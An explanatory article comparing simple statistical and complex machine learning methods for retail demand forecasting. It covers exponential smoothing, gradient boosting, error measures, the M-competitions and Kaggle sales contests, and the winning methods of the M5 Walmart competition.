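# Simple versus complex models in retail demand forecasting

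## The forecasting problem and the models compared

Retail demand forecasting means estimating how many units of each product customers will buy at each store over the coming days, weeks or months. Retailers use the forecasts to order stock, plan deliveries and schedule staff. Software does most of the forecasting because there are too many combinations of product and store for a planning team to work through by hand. In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) put Walmart at roughly 200,000 products and more than 10,000 stores, which makes 2 billion combinations.

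For decades, retail forecasting software has relied on short statistical formulas. The best known is exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent days more weight than old ones. Newer alternatives include gradient boosting and neural networks, which can fit much more complex patterns. Forecasters dispute how much accuracy the newer methods add and whether the gain justifies the extra computing and the loss of transparency.

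### One product in one store

The sales history of one shampoo in one supermarket is a series of daily counts, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 0 from Monday to Sunday. This is called a product-store series, or a series for an SKU (stock-keeping unit) at a location, and it is the series that matters for restocking the shelf. Many such series are intermittent, with many zero days between occasional purchases. Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018), in *Retail forecasting*, classified the daily sales of 1,373 household cleaning products at a UK retailer and found 861 of them strongly intermittent.

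A zero in the sales data is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that nobody wanted the shampoo or that the shelf was empty. A forecast based on zeros from empty shelves will be too low, while the forecast for the rival brand that shoppers bought instead will be too high. Forecasters can't tell the two kinds of zero apart without a record of what was on the shelf.

Supermarket sales are noisy, but they usually have a weekly cycle and a yearly one, and some products also follow paydays. Christmas falls on the same date every year, but Easter and Ramadan move, so a model that uses only the day of the year will miss them. Promotions are harder to forecast because a special display can multiply sales several times over, and shoppers who stock up on something that keeps, like shampoo, then buy less of it in the following weeks. Part of the increase comes from other brands in the same category.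 The retailer knows its own prices and promotions in advance but has to rely on forecasts for the weather, so temperature can improve an ice cream forecast only as far ahead as the weather forecast is accurate.

The same bottle of shampoo is included in several other forecasts. The store's distribution centre typically works with weekly totals for all the stores it serves. Buyers who place advance orders need the total for the chain, and the hair care manager budgets for the whole category by the week or month. These totals are much smoother than the product-store series, since a quiet day in one store tends to coincide with a busy one in another, but they lack the detail needed for a shelf order.

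If a retailer forecasts every level separately, the store forecasts will generally not add up to the chain forecast. The two oldest remedies are *bottom-up* and *top-down* forecasting. Bottom-up forecasting predicts each product-store series and sums the results to get forecasts for departments, stores and the chain. Top-down forecasting predicts the total and divides it by past shares. If the chain expects to sell 500 bottles next week and a store usually accounts for 2% of them, that store gets a forecast of 10. A retailer can also start at a middle level, such as the department, then sum upwards and divide downwards.

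The choice between bottom-up and top-down forecasting depends on how similar the series are. Fildes and colleagues conclude from earlier research that bottom-up forecasting is better when the series differ a lot, especially when each product has its own promotions, because a chain total hides them. Top-down forecasting can be better when many similar series have short histories. In their example, sales of every ice cream flavour peak in summer, but the peak may be invisible in the few sales of an unpopular flavour and obvious in the combined sales of all flavours. Bottom-up forecasting also has a weakness at the top of the hierarchy, because errors shared by thousands of small forecasts, such as a missed upward trend, accumulate in the sum, whereas independent errors largely cancel.

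### Statistical methods

Simple exponential smoothing keeps one number for each series, the *level*, which is its current estimate of average daily sales. After each day it corrects the level by a fraction of the last error:

new level = old level + α × (latest sale − old level)

The smoothing weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. If the level is 4, the store sells 6 and α is 0.2, the error is 2 and the new level is 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. This equals the weighted average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6. Repeating this update daily averages the entire sales history, with a weight of 0.2 on the latest sale, 0.16 on the one before, 0.128 on the one before that, and so on. When α is 1, the forecast is the last sale, and when α is near 0, the forecast hardly moves. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen write in the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing* that values up to about 0.2 typically work well for product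 demand because the underlying level tends to be fairly stable.

The simple version forecasts 4.4 for tomorrow and every day after that. Holt's method adds a second smoothed number for the trend, which many forecasters damp so that growth levels off. The Holt-Winters method adds seasonal terms, for example one for each day of the week, and updates them in the same way. If Saturday demand is 1.5 times the level, a level of 4.4 gives a Saturday forecast of 6.6. Five kinds of trend, three kinds of seasonality and two ways of treating random error make 30 models, and modern software picks one for each series automatically.

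ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models are a second family. They predict a value from a weighted sum of recent values and forecast errors, often after replacing the series with its changes from one day to the next. In ARIMA(p,d,q), p is the number of past values, d is the number of times the forecaster takes differences, and q is the number of past errors. The two families overlap, since simple exponential smoothing is equivalent to an ARIMA(0,1,1) model (SAS, *Equations for the Smoothing Models*).

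Neither family is well suited to a series that is mostly zeros. An exponential smoothing forecast jumps after each sale and then falls towards zero until the next one, so it is highest just after a purchase, which is often when the store reorders. Croston's method, which dates from 1972, avoids this by separately smoothing the sizes of the non-zero sales and the times between them. If a typical purchase is 2 units and one comes every 5 days, the forecast is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 units a day until the next sale. This is a rate, so it doesn't predict which day the sale will fall on. It is also slightly biased, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages, and the Syntetos-Boylan approximation is a common correction. In *Count data and intermittent demand*, another chapter of their textbook, Kolassa and co-authors write that no other method has consistently beaten Croston's with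 that correction. Fildes and colleagues are less positive. They note that most tests of these methods used spare parts and industrial goods, and that the one retail test they found, which looked at the whole range of possible sales, gave poor results for Croston's method.

In their basic form, all of these methods use only past sales. Regression adds explanatory variables. It predicts sales by starting from a baseline, adding units for a Saturday or a promotion, and subtracting units for each extra penny on the price. For small counts, forecasters use versions based on the Poisson or negative binomial distribution, which allow only whole numbers from zero upwards. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA can also include explanatory variables, so using prices and promotions does not set a model apart from statistical methods. Extra variables do not always improve forecasts. Fildes and colleagues cite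 one study in which adding the promotions of competing products reduced absolute error by about 12%, and another, on intermittent series, in which the best models used only the day of the week.

### Gradient boosting and neural networks

The newer methods are usually called machine learning, but people don't agree on which methods the term covers. In their chapter *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Kolassa and co-authors say that exponential smoothing and ARIMA could certainly count as machine learning too. Looking at what each model does is more useful than relying on the label.

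Gradient boosting builds on decision trees, which split past days into groups by simple rules, such as "price below £2.50", and predict the average sales of the group a new day falls into. Forecasts from one small tree are crude, so boosting adds many trees together, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Four invented days can show how this works, with two inputs: sales on the same weekday one week earlier (a *lagged* value) and today's price.

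| Day | Sales a week earlier | Price | Actual sales | Error of the average (5) | Error after tree 1 | Error after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | £3 | 1 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | £2 | 3 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 8 | £3 | 7 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 8 | £2 | 9 | +4 | +1 | 0 |

The starting forecast is the average of the four days, 5. The first tree uses the single split that most reduces the error, which is on lagged sales. It subtracts 3 if last week's figure was below 5 and adds 3 if it was above. That leaves errors of 1 unit in either direction. The second tree splits on price, subtracting 1 at £3 and adding 1 at £2. For a new day with lagged sales of 8 and a price of £2, the forecast is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

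On real data, software such as LightGBM and XGBoost builds hundreds or thousands of trees, each with more splits, and adds only a fraction of each tree's correction so that no single tree fits too much of the noise. With several splits in a tree, the model can also pick up effects that depend on one another, such as a price cut that raises sales on Fridays but hardly at all on Mondays. A regression includes such an effect only if someone adds it. The weakness of trees is that they predict averages of past outcomes, so if the store has never charged less than £2, a tree will give £1.50 the same forecast as £2.

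A neural network can take the same inputs. Each unit in the network multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Many units form a layer, whose outputs go into the next layer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them all together, over many passes through the data, to reduce the error. A network's forecast therefore changes gradually as the price changes, whereas a tree's forecast moves in steps. This smoothness is not always an advantage. In *Tree Models*, a set of training slides for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Alexe writes that trees usually do better on data in tables because networks tend towards solutions that are too smooth and irrelevant inputs affect them more. That comparison covers tables in general, but sales histories also have an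 order in time, which some networks can use directly.

### Local and global models

Any of these models can be fitted to one series or to many. A *local* model is fitted to one series, so a retailer with 30,000 product-store series needs 30,000 models. A *global* model is fitted to all the series together, a practice also known as cross-learning. In practice, exponential smoothing is nearly always local, and gradient boosting in retail is usually global.

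A global model uses one function to forecast every series, even for products as different as shampoo, charcoal and birthday cards. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that this need not be more restrictive than using local models, because some single function can produce the same forecasts as any set of local models. A forecasting function turns a history into a forecast. If all the histories differ, one function can map each of them to the forecast its own local model would have made. If two histories are identical, the local method would have given them the same forecast anyway. The series therefore do not have to resemble each other for a global model to work.

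The proof assumes that the function takes the whole sales history as input. A global model that uses only the last 28 days must give the same forecast for two products with identical sales over those days, even if their December sales were very different. Separate local models could forecast them differently. Global models therefore need a longer memory than local ones, or extra inputs such as product and store labels. The proof also shows only that a suitable function exists, not that a given algorithm will find it. In practice, pooling provides far more data for estimating each parameter.

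### Scoring a forecast

A *point forecast* is a single number, such as 4.4 bottles. Scoring point forecasts by their average absolute error can be badly misleading for intermittent series. If a store sells 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 units over ten days, the mean is 1 a day and the median, the middle value, is 0. A forecast of 1 for every day has a total absolute error of 12, while a forecast of 0 has a total of 10. The forecast of 0 scores better, but a store that ordered according to it would never stock the product. Squaring the errors before adding them reverses the ranking, with a total of 32 for the forecast of 1 and 42 for the forecast of 0.

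Raising a forecast slightly increases the absolute error by the same small amount on every day with lower sales and reduces it by that amount on every day with higher sales. The total is therefore smallest when the two groups of days are equal in number, which happens at the median. Squared error gives large misses more weight, so the mean minimizes it instead. The mean and median are the same for symmetric data, but they differ for slow-moving products. In *Error measures*, another chapter of the textbook, Kolassa and co-authors plot Poisson demand with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units, and the median is zero in all three cases, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error. Dividing the absolute error by a constant, as several popular measures do, does not change which forecast scores best. Percentage errors do not solve the problem either, because they require dividing by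 zero on days without sales.

Squared errors have a drawback of their own, which is that fast-selling products swamp the rest. The *root mean squared scaled error* (RMSSE) deals with this by comparing the forecast with how much the series normally jumps about:

RMSSE = √(mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared day-to-day change in the past data)

The denominator of the RMSSE is the mean squared error of the naive forecast, which predicts that each day's sales will equal the previous day's, over the history since the product's first sale. Suppose past sales were 2, 4, 2 and 4 units. Each change is 2 units, so the mean squared change is 4. If a model forecasts 3 units for each of the next two days and the store sells 4 and then 2, both errors are 1 unit and the mean squared error is 1. The RMSSE, for which lower is better, is then √(1 ÷ 4) = 0.5.

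The M5 competition of 2020, which used Walmart's sales, combined these scores into one figure for the whole retailer by taking a weighted average, the *weighted RMSSE* or WRMSSE. Each series is weighted by its revenue over the last 28 days of the training data (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). If one product brings in three quarters of the revenue and has an RMSSE of 0.6, and another brings in the remaining quarter with an RMSSE of 1.0, the pair scores 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.7. The organisers did this at 12 levels of aggregation, from the product in one store up to the total for all stores, and gave each level equal weight. The product-store forecasts, which determine what goes on the shelf, therefore directly make up one twelfth of the score, the same share as the single series of total sales.

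A store that stocks exactly the mean will often run out. To decide how much to stock, it needs a *quantile forecast*, a number that sales should stay at or below with a stated probability. If the 90% quantile for tomorrow is 5 bottles, sales should exceed 5 on about one such day in ten. The score for a quantile forecast is the *pinball loss*. For the 90% quantile, each unit of sales above the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit below it adds 0.1. With a forecast of 5, selling 8 gives a loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while selling 2 gives 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Because forecasting a unit too low adds nine times as much loss as forecasting a unit too high, the average loss is lowest when sales are at or below the forecast on nine days in ten. At the 50% quantile the two penalties are equal, so the pinball loss is half the absolute error and the median minimizes it.

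### Three meanings of "complex"

People who call gradient boosting complex and exponential smoothing simple may mean that gradient boosting can fit almost any pattern, that it trains on many series at once, or that it is hard to inspect, so a planner cannot work out why it made a given forecast or what to change. A LightGBM model fitted to an entire retail chain has all three properties, so they are easy to conflate.

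Pooled training data, a flexible form and opacity do not always occur together. A global linear regression that predicts tomorrow's sales from the last 28 days trains on every series, but its form is rigid and its 29 coefficients fit on half a page. A neural network fitted to the shampoo in one store is flexible and hard to inspect, but it uses no data from other products. A single decision tree with three or four splits can fit patterns that a straight line cannot, and anyone can read it. A model can also be opaque without a flexible form or pooled data. ARIMA is a linear model of one series, but Petropoulos and colleagues recall that choosing the right version used to take so much skill that practitioners regarded ARIMA models as black boxes.

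Even parameter counts don't clearly rank the models by complexity. Simple exponential smoothing has two parameters per series, a weight and a starting level, so fitting it to 30,000 series takes 60,000 parameters, while the global regression has 29 in total. Montero-Manso and Hyndman measure complexity by how many different functions a method could fit to the whole set of series. By that measure, fitting exponential smoothing separately to even a moderate number of series is more complex than fitting one global neural network with thousands of parameters. In their experiments on standard test data, global linear models had competitive accuracy while using about a thousandth as many parameters as local methods.

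A test that compares a global LightGBM model with exponential smoothing fitted series by series changes both the form of the model and the data it trains on, and often adds prices and promotions as well. If LightGBM wins, a retailer cannot tell from the difference in accuracy alone whether the gain came from the trees, from training across many series, or from the price and promotion data.

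## Forecasting competitions before M5

In a forecasting competition, the organisers hold back the latest part of each series, collect forecasts of it from many people and score them the same way. The best known are the M-competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. Many forecasters concluded from the first three, held between 1982 and 2000, that simple methods were hard to beat. The results of the fourth, in 2018, were harder to interpret. By then machine learning methods had won sales forecasting contests on the data science website Kaggle, but forecasting researchers had largely overlooked those contests.

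### M1, M2 and M3

The argument began in 1979, when Makridakis and Michèle Hibon told the Royal Statistical Society that simple methods had forecast 111 series better than ARIMA models. Analysts at the time chose ARIMA models by hand, using the Box-Jenkins procedure. Several statisticians in the audience did not believe the result. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* quotes one of them, Chris Chatfield, who suspected that Makridakis and Hibon were just "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins".

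Makridakis responded by letting specialists run their own methods. In M1, which Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) reported in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, seven experts applied 24 methods to as many as 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from companies, industries and national statistics. Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so it was run on a sample of only 111. Across all 111 series, neither Box-Jenkins nor any other leading method had an average rank significantly different from that of simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data.

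Although the methods tied overall, those with a trend ranked higher on yearly series, while simple smoothing ranked higher on monthly series and on company data. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophisticated methods lose their advantage when the data are very random. If they are right, simple methods should do relatively well in retail, where the sales of one product in one store are mostly noise.

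M1 had no clear winner, because the ranking also depended on the error measure. In his response in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983), the US Navy supply officer Everette Gardner noted that a Bayesian method had the lowest squared error but was mediocre on other measures. Rudolf Lewandowski's method had the lowest median percentage error in the sample of 111 series. Gardner considered squared error the most important measure for inventory, since safety stocks depend on it. On that measure, Holt's method also beat an average of six methods, although M1's organisers had recommended averaging.

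M2, published in 1993, was much smaller. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* lists 29 series, 23 of them from collaborating companies. Five of the entrants were expert forecasters who had background information about the series, but it did not help them much. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) calculated that two simple methods, a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast and an average of exponential smoothing forecasts, had percentage errors 27% lower, on average, than those of the five experts and two ARIMA-type models.

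M3 had 3,003 series and 24 methods, and Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, presented it as confirmation of the earlier results. Its main score was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which averages this ratio over all forecasts:

absolute error ÷ ((actual + forecast) ÷ 2)

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of the actual and forecast values, then averages the results. If a shop sells 80 units and the forecast was 120, the error is 40 and the average is 100, which gives 40%. Like other percentage errors, sMAPE fails on days without sales, when any positive forecast scores 200%. M3 avoided this problem by including only series whose values were all positive, a rule that would exclude most product-store series.

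A new method called Theta won with an sMAPE of 13.0%. That was 16% lower than the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast's 15.5%, but only 4% lower than the 13.6% of exponential smoothing with a damped trend. Box-Jenkins had 14.0%, and the only neural network had 14.1%.

Whether M3 was a victory for simplicity is debatable. Hyndman calls the original description of Theta highly complicated and confusing. He and Baki Billah later showed, in 2003, that it amounts to averaging a straight-line regression with a form of simple exponential smoothing. Another top performer, the commercial package ForecastPro, chose automatically between two familiar kinds of model, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, but its selection procedure was not simple.

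In 2006, Sven Crone gave neural network specialists a second chance by organising a contest on 111 of M3's monthly series. None of the more than 60 algorithms submitted beat Theta. Hyndman attributes this to the series being too short to fit a good network, since the longest had 126 observations.

### Green and Armstrong's review

In 2015 Green and Armstrong generalised from results like these to forecasting as a whole. They called a method simple if the users of its forecasts could understand it well enough to explain how it works, how it represents prior knowledge, how its parts fit together and how the forecast bears on their decision. They did not count the number of variables or the effort of building the model as complexity. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and in 81 of the comparisons (84%) the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave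 figures, the errors of complex methods were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong also repeatedly asked colleagues for evidence in favour of complexity, but found no paper in which complex methods were more accurate overall.

The definition covers only one of the three meanings of "complex", the difficulty of inspecting a model. It classes averages of several forecasts as simple, along with Rule-Based Forecasting, an expert system that Armstrong had helped to develop and that applies dozens of rules. Green and Armstrong made these classifications themselves and described their estimate as crude. Their 84% also counts ties as successes for simplicity, and the comparisons extend beyond sales to elections, venture capital and television audiences.

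The bigger problem is that the 27% depends on which complex methods researchers tried. For M1, Green and Armstrong found that two simple methods had an error 34% lower than the average of 16 others. A few very bad methods can produce such a gap. When they repeated the exercise for M3, the difference was less than 1%, and Theta, the winner, was not one of the three methods they counted as simple. They thought the gap had shrunk because entrants had learned to use exponential smoothing and had stopped submitting the complex methods that failed badly. A retailer choosing software needs to know how well the best complex method performs, which can't be learned from an average of the methods in use at the time.

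### Machine learning on one series at a time

In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (PLOS ONE, 2018), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos tested machine learning more directly. They took 1,045 monthly series from M3, each between 81 and 126 months long, and held back the last 18 months of each for testing. They compared eight statistical methods with ten machine learning methods, including several neural networks, a single regression tree and nearest-neighbour matching, but not gradient boosting. Before training the machine learning models, they removed trend and seasonality from the data and stabilised its variance.

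For forecasts one month ahead, the most accurate machine learning method, a Bayesian neural network, had an sMAPE of 8.17%, compared with 7.12% for automatically selected exponential smoothing. Even the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, at 8.58%, beat eight of the ten machine learning methods. Only the two best networks were included in the full 18-month test, and the table compares the better of them with some of the statistical methods. Its second score, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), is the forecast's average absolute error divided by the average absolute error, on the past data, of repeating the value from the same month a year earlier.

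| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Computing time (plain no-change forecast = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 10.89 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Damped-trend exponential smoothing | 11.02 | 0.92 | 2.1 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 11.26 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| ARIMA | 11.28 | 0.89 | 73.5 |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09 | 0.93 | 141.9 |
| Seasonally adjusted no-change forecast | 12.77 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

The Bayesian network beat simple exponential smoothing on MASE, so the paper's abstract is a little too strong in describing machine learning as dominated on both measures. But the network took almost 90 times as long to compute and still lost to Theta on both measures.

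The usual objection is that each network was trained on a single series. The standard network in the study used up to five recent months as inputs and had twice as many hidden units as inputs, plus one. With five inputs, it had 11 hidden units and 78 weights, estimated from 63 to 108 months of data. A network of that size can easily memorise noise, and there are signs that this one did. It fitted past data more closely than ARIMA, with an error of 2.11% against 2.59%, but its forecasts one month ahead were worse, with an error of 8.39% against 7.19%.

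A global network could have trained on all 1,045 series together, which contain at least 65,000 months of data. Makridakis and colleagues did not try this, although they acknowledged that longer series might have changed the result. Their models also used no prices, promotions or other explanatory variables. The study is good evidence against fitting a separate network to each short series, but few large retailers would want to do that.

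### M4

M4's first results came out later in 2018. The competition used 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly. *The M4 Competition*, the full account of the results, covers 61 methods, including benchmarks. The organisers expected simple methods to be nearly as accurate as the best ones. Their main benchmark was an average of three exponential smoothing methods. According to a shorter paper with the same main title, *The M4 Competition* (2018), all six pure machine learning entries were less accurate than this benchmark, and only one was more accurate than the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. Yet the two most accurate methods in the competition both used machine learning.

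Slawek Smyl, then a data scientist at Uber, won the M4 competition with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Exponential smoothing first estimated a level and seasonal factors for each series. Dividing the data by these put all series on a similar scale, and the network learned to predict how the rescaled values would continue. Its predictions were then multiplied by the level and seasonal factors to produce the forecasts. For example, if the level was 200, the network predicted 1.05 and the factor for December was 1.3, the December forecast was 200 × 1.05 × 1.3 = 273. Each series had its own smoothing weights and seasonal factors, while the network learned from many series at once. Smyl trained the two parts together, so the smoothing was also adjusted to improve the network's predictions.

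Pablo Montero-Manso, who later co-authored the proof about global models, came second with three colleagues. They produced a set of standard forecasts for each series, nearly all from statistical methods, and averaged them. They used XGBoost only to set the weights for this average, training it on thousands of series to choose weights based on features such as the strength of a series' trend and seasonality. For example, if exponential smoothing predicted 100 and had a weight of 0.7, and ARIMA predicted 120 and had a weight of 0.3, the combined forecast was 106.

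M4 ranked entries by the average of sMAPE and MASE, each divided by the score of the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. The benchmark scored 0.898. Smyl won with 0.821, about 9% lower, and Montero-Manso's team came second with 0.838, about 7% lower. Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov finished sixth with 0.848, about 6% below the benchmark, by taking the median of four statistical forecasts: two kinds of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and a version of Theta. Their method fitted each series separately and achieved roughly two thirds of the winner's improvement over the benchmark.

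Machine learning researchers could claim M4 as a success, since a neural network came first and gradient boosting second. Statisticians could reply that the winner contained exponential smoothing, that the runner-up was a weighted average of mostly statistical forecasts, and that machine learning on its own had failed. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, report that Tim Januschowski and colleagues consider the labels "machine learning" and "statistical" too vague to classify methods by. Januschowski's group prefers distinctions such as global versus local models, and M4 gave a clearer result on that distinction because both leading methods were global, meaning they learned across series. Michael Gilliland, whom Bojer and Meldgaard also cite, argued that the gains were too small to justify the added complexity and cost.

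Forecasters at Google and the developers of ForecastPro complained instead that M4 was unlike much of the forecasting that companies do, because most of its series were monthly, quarterly or yearly and entrants got no prices, promotions or product hierarchy.

### Sales contests on Kaggle

Companies had been setting more realistic tasks on Kaggle since 2014, usually with a cash prize. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviewed six of these contests, four of them involving retail sales. The last column of the table comes from the paper's 2020 version and gives the winner's error relative to the better of two naive forecasts, one repeating the last value and the other repeating the value from one season earlier. Each contest used its own error measure, so the percentages cannot be compared across rows.

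| Contest | What entrants forecast | Series | Winning method | Error compared with naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | Weekly sales per department and store | 3,331 | Statistical methods on jointly cleaned data | 27% lower |
| Walmart stormy weather, 2015 | Daily sales per product and store | 255 | Smoothed baseline plus global linear regression | 30% lower |
| Rossmann (drugstores), 2015 | Daily sales per store | 1,115 | XGBoost | 74% lower |
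| Corporación Favorita (groceries), 2018 | Daily sales per product and store | About 210,000 | LightGBM and neural networks | 60% lower |

Statistical methods won both Walmart contests. In the first, the winner applied a matrix method to each department, which kept the seasonal and holiday patterns shared across stores and filtered out the rest. The winner then forecast the cleaned series mainly with exponential smoothing and ARIMA, though one exponential smoothing model on the cleaned data would have been enough to win. The winner thus learned from many series at once without using trees or a neural network. The third-placed entry, only 4% worse, aligned holidays from year to year and averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year, with adjustments for growth and warm days. In the second contest, on stormy weather, entrants filled in gaps around storms and could see the sales before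 and after each gap, so the task was not quite forecasting.

Machine learning overtook conventional time series models in the Rossmann competition, three years before M4. The winner combined many XGBoost models and put most of the effort into their inputs, which included moving averages of past sales and the number of days before and after each promotion or holiday. Because tree models can't extend a trend, the winner used a separate linear regression for it. The best reported entry built on conventional time series models came 26th, 11% behind the winner, and even it used XGBoost to correct the errors of its ARIMA and exponential smoothing forecasts.

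In the competition to forecast sales at Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador, every top entry with a published description used LightGBM, neural networks or both. The winner trained a separate model for each of the 16 days ahead and used at most five months of sales history, although more than four years were available. Using so little history is surprising for a business with yearly seasonality, but Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that the short horizon and the trend in the data may explain why it worked.

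The data in these contests were very different from those in the M-competitions. About 95% of M3 and M4 series were monthly, quarterly or yearly, and they typically had strong trends, with each value close to the one before. The sales series were daily or weekly and much less predictable, especially at Favorita. M4 excluded intermittent series, but more than 98% of the series at Favorita, at Rossmann and in the stormy weather contest contained zeros. The sales series were also longer, with up to 1,684 days at Favorita compared with at most 126 observations in M3. Rossmann and Favorita also gave entrants store details and advance information about promotions and holidays, and Favorita added product categories.

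Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that machine learning does better on detailed, intermittent data with useful outside information. They acknowledge that timing could also explain the results. XGBoost was not yet usable during the first Walmart contest and was still new during the second, so nobody knows whether statistical methods would win those contests today.

The large margins over naive forecasts also need careful interpretation. At Rossmann, the winner was only 31% better than a lookup table of median sales by store, weekday, year and promotion status. Most of the gap to the naive forecast therefore came from calendar and promotion data, which a regression could also use. Bojer and Meldgaard left exponential smoothing out of their own benchmarks because it would have required them to fill in missing data, so the 60% margin at Favorita is weak evidence of the gain over a well-tuned statistical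 method. Kaggle also let entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on part of the test data, which favours methods with many settings to adjust. Many of the top 25 entrants never described their methods.

Bojer and Meldgaard used M5 to test their conclusions. Before it ended, they predicted that the winner would use cross-learning and that gradient boosting and neural networks would beat the statistical benchmarks. The winner used LightGBM, a gradient boosting method.

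## The M5 accuracy competition

M5 ran from March to June 2020 and was the first M-competition held on Kaggle. It used daily sales from one retailer, Walmart, and gave entrants the price and calendar data that M4 had lacked. One part, the accuracy competition, was for point forecasts, and the other was for quantile forecasts. In the accuracy competition, the winning set of LightGBM models had an error 22.4% lower than the best exponential smoothing benchmark, whereas the winners of M3 and M4 had beaten their benchmarks by less than 10%. Almost all the M5 winner's gain came from forecasts of totals, such as the sales of a whole store or department. For individual products in individual stores, its error was only about 3% lower than the benchmark's.

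### Data and rules

Walmart supplied the unit sales of 3,049 products in 10 stores (four in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin), giving 30,490 product-store series. The products belonged to seven departments in three categories (foods, household goods and hobbies). The organisers also added the series up in 11 ways, from one product across a state to everything sold in all ten stores, bringing the total to 42,840 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*).

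The sales records began in January 2011, and entrants had to forecast each of the 28 days from 23 May to 19 June 2016. They submitted forecasts only for the product-store series, 853,720 numbers in all, and the organisers summed these to score the other levels. The forecasts for stores, departments and the chain were therefore always consistent. Entrants could still work top-down, by splitting higher-level forecasts into product-store forecasts before submitting them.

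Besides past sales, entrants received the average weekly price of each product in each store and a list of holidays and sporting, cultural and religious events. They also knew which days stores in each state accepted SNAP benefits, the federal food aid for low-income households. These benefits raise food sales. The data did not include ordinary promotions such as displays or coupons.

The 28 days before the test period served as a practice period. Until the end of May, teams could submit up to five sets of forecasts for it each day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the sales for those days and closed the leaderboard, so during June teams worked on the test period without feedback. Each team chose one submission to count. If it did not choose, Kaggle used the one with the best score in the practice period. In total, 5,507 teams competed for $50,000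 in prizes.

### The winning methods

The organisers compared every entry with ES_bu, the most accurate of their 24 benchmarks. For ES_bu, software picked an exponential smoothing model for each product-store series, and the organisers summed those forecasts to get the forecasts for higher levels. In Makridakis and colleagues' October 2020 preprint, ES_bu has a WRMSSE of 0.671 and the winning entry has 0.520. Each of the top five entries beat ES_bu by more than 20%, and each of the top 50 by more than 14%.

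The winner was YeonJun In, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience. Like ES_bu, In's method forecast the product-store series and summed the forecasts, but it used LightGBM models that each learned from many series. Ten models each covered one store, 30 each covered one category in one store, and 70 each covered one department in one store. Each of these 110 models had two versions, making 220 in total. Six models forecast each product-store series, two each for its store, category and department, and the final forecast was their plain average.

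The recursive version forecast the first day, treated that forecast as a recorded sale, used it to forecast the second day, and so on to day 28. This kept its information seemingly up to date, but an early mistake carried forward into later days. The direct version used only recorded sales, however far ahead it was forecasting. In tests on the last four 28-day periods of the data, the recursive models were more accurate on average but less consistent from one period to the next, so the winner combined them with the direct models.

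In and Jung (2022), in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*, describe the training as partial pooling. The models were global in that each learned from hundreds or thousands of series, but all of a model's series came from a single store. Their inputs were past sales, prices, events, the calendar, and labels for the product and its department. To suit series with many zeros, the winner used a loss based on the Tweedie distribution, which allows a large share of exact zeros alongside occasional high values.

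Matthias Anderer came second with a method designed around the scoring rule, described in *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (Anderer and Li, 2021). He trained LightGBM models for each store on product labels, prices and the calendar, but gave them no recent sales. The models could learn that a product sells well on Saturdays, but not that its sales had picked up the previous week. To get the overall level right, he forecast total sales separately with N-BEATS, a neural network that uses only the past values of a series.

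Anderer then adjusted the LightGBM models until their forecasts added up to roughly the network's total. The adjustment was a multiplier on the training loss's penalty for low forecasts. A multiplier above 1 increases this penalty, which pushes all the forecasts up, and a multiplier below 1 pushes them down. For the test period, Anderer settled on 0.95 and averaged five versions with multipliers between 0.90 and 0.99, for a total of 50 models across the ten stores. Anderer and Li acknowledge that the method gives up some accuracy on individual products to improve the totals. They considered this worthwhile because M5 gave every level of aggregation equal weight.

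Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong placed third by averaging the forecasts of 43 recurrent neural networks. Smyl had also used recurrent networks in M4, but combined them with exponential smoothing. The pair's 43 networks were copies of 12, saved at the points in training when each had forecast past data best. They used about 100 inputs, similar to the winner's. During training, the networks took their own sampled predictions as input instead of actual sales, much as they must when forecasting several weeks ahead. Jeon and Seong tested them on fourteen 28-day periods, more than any other prize winner.

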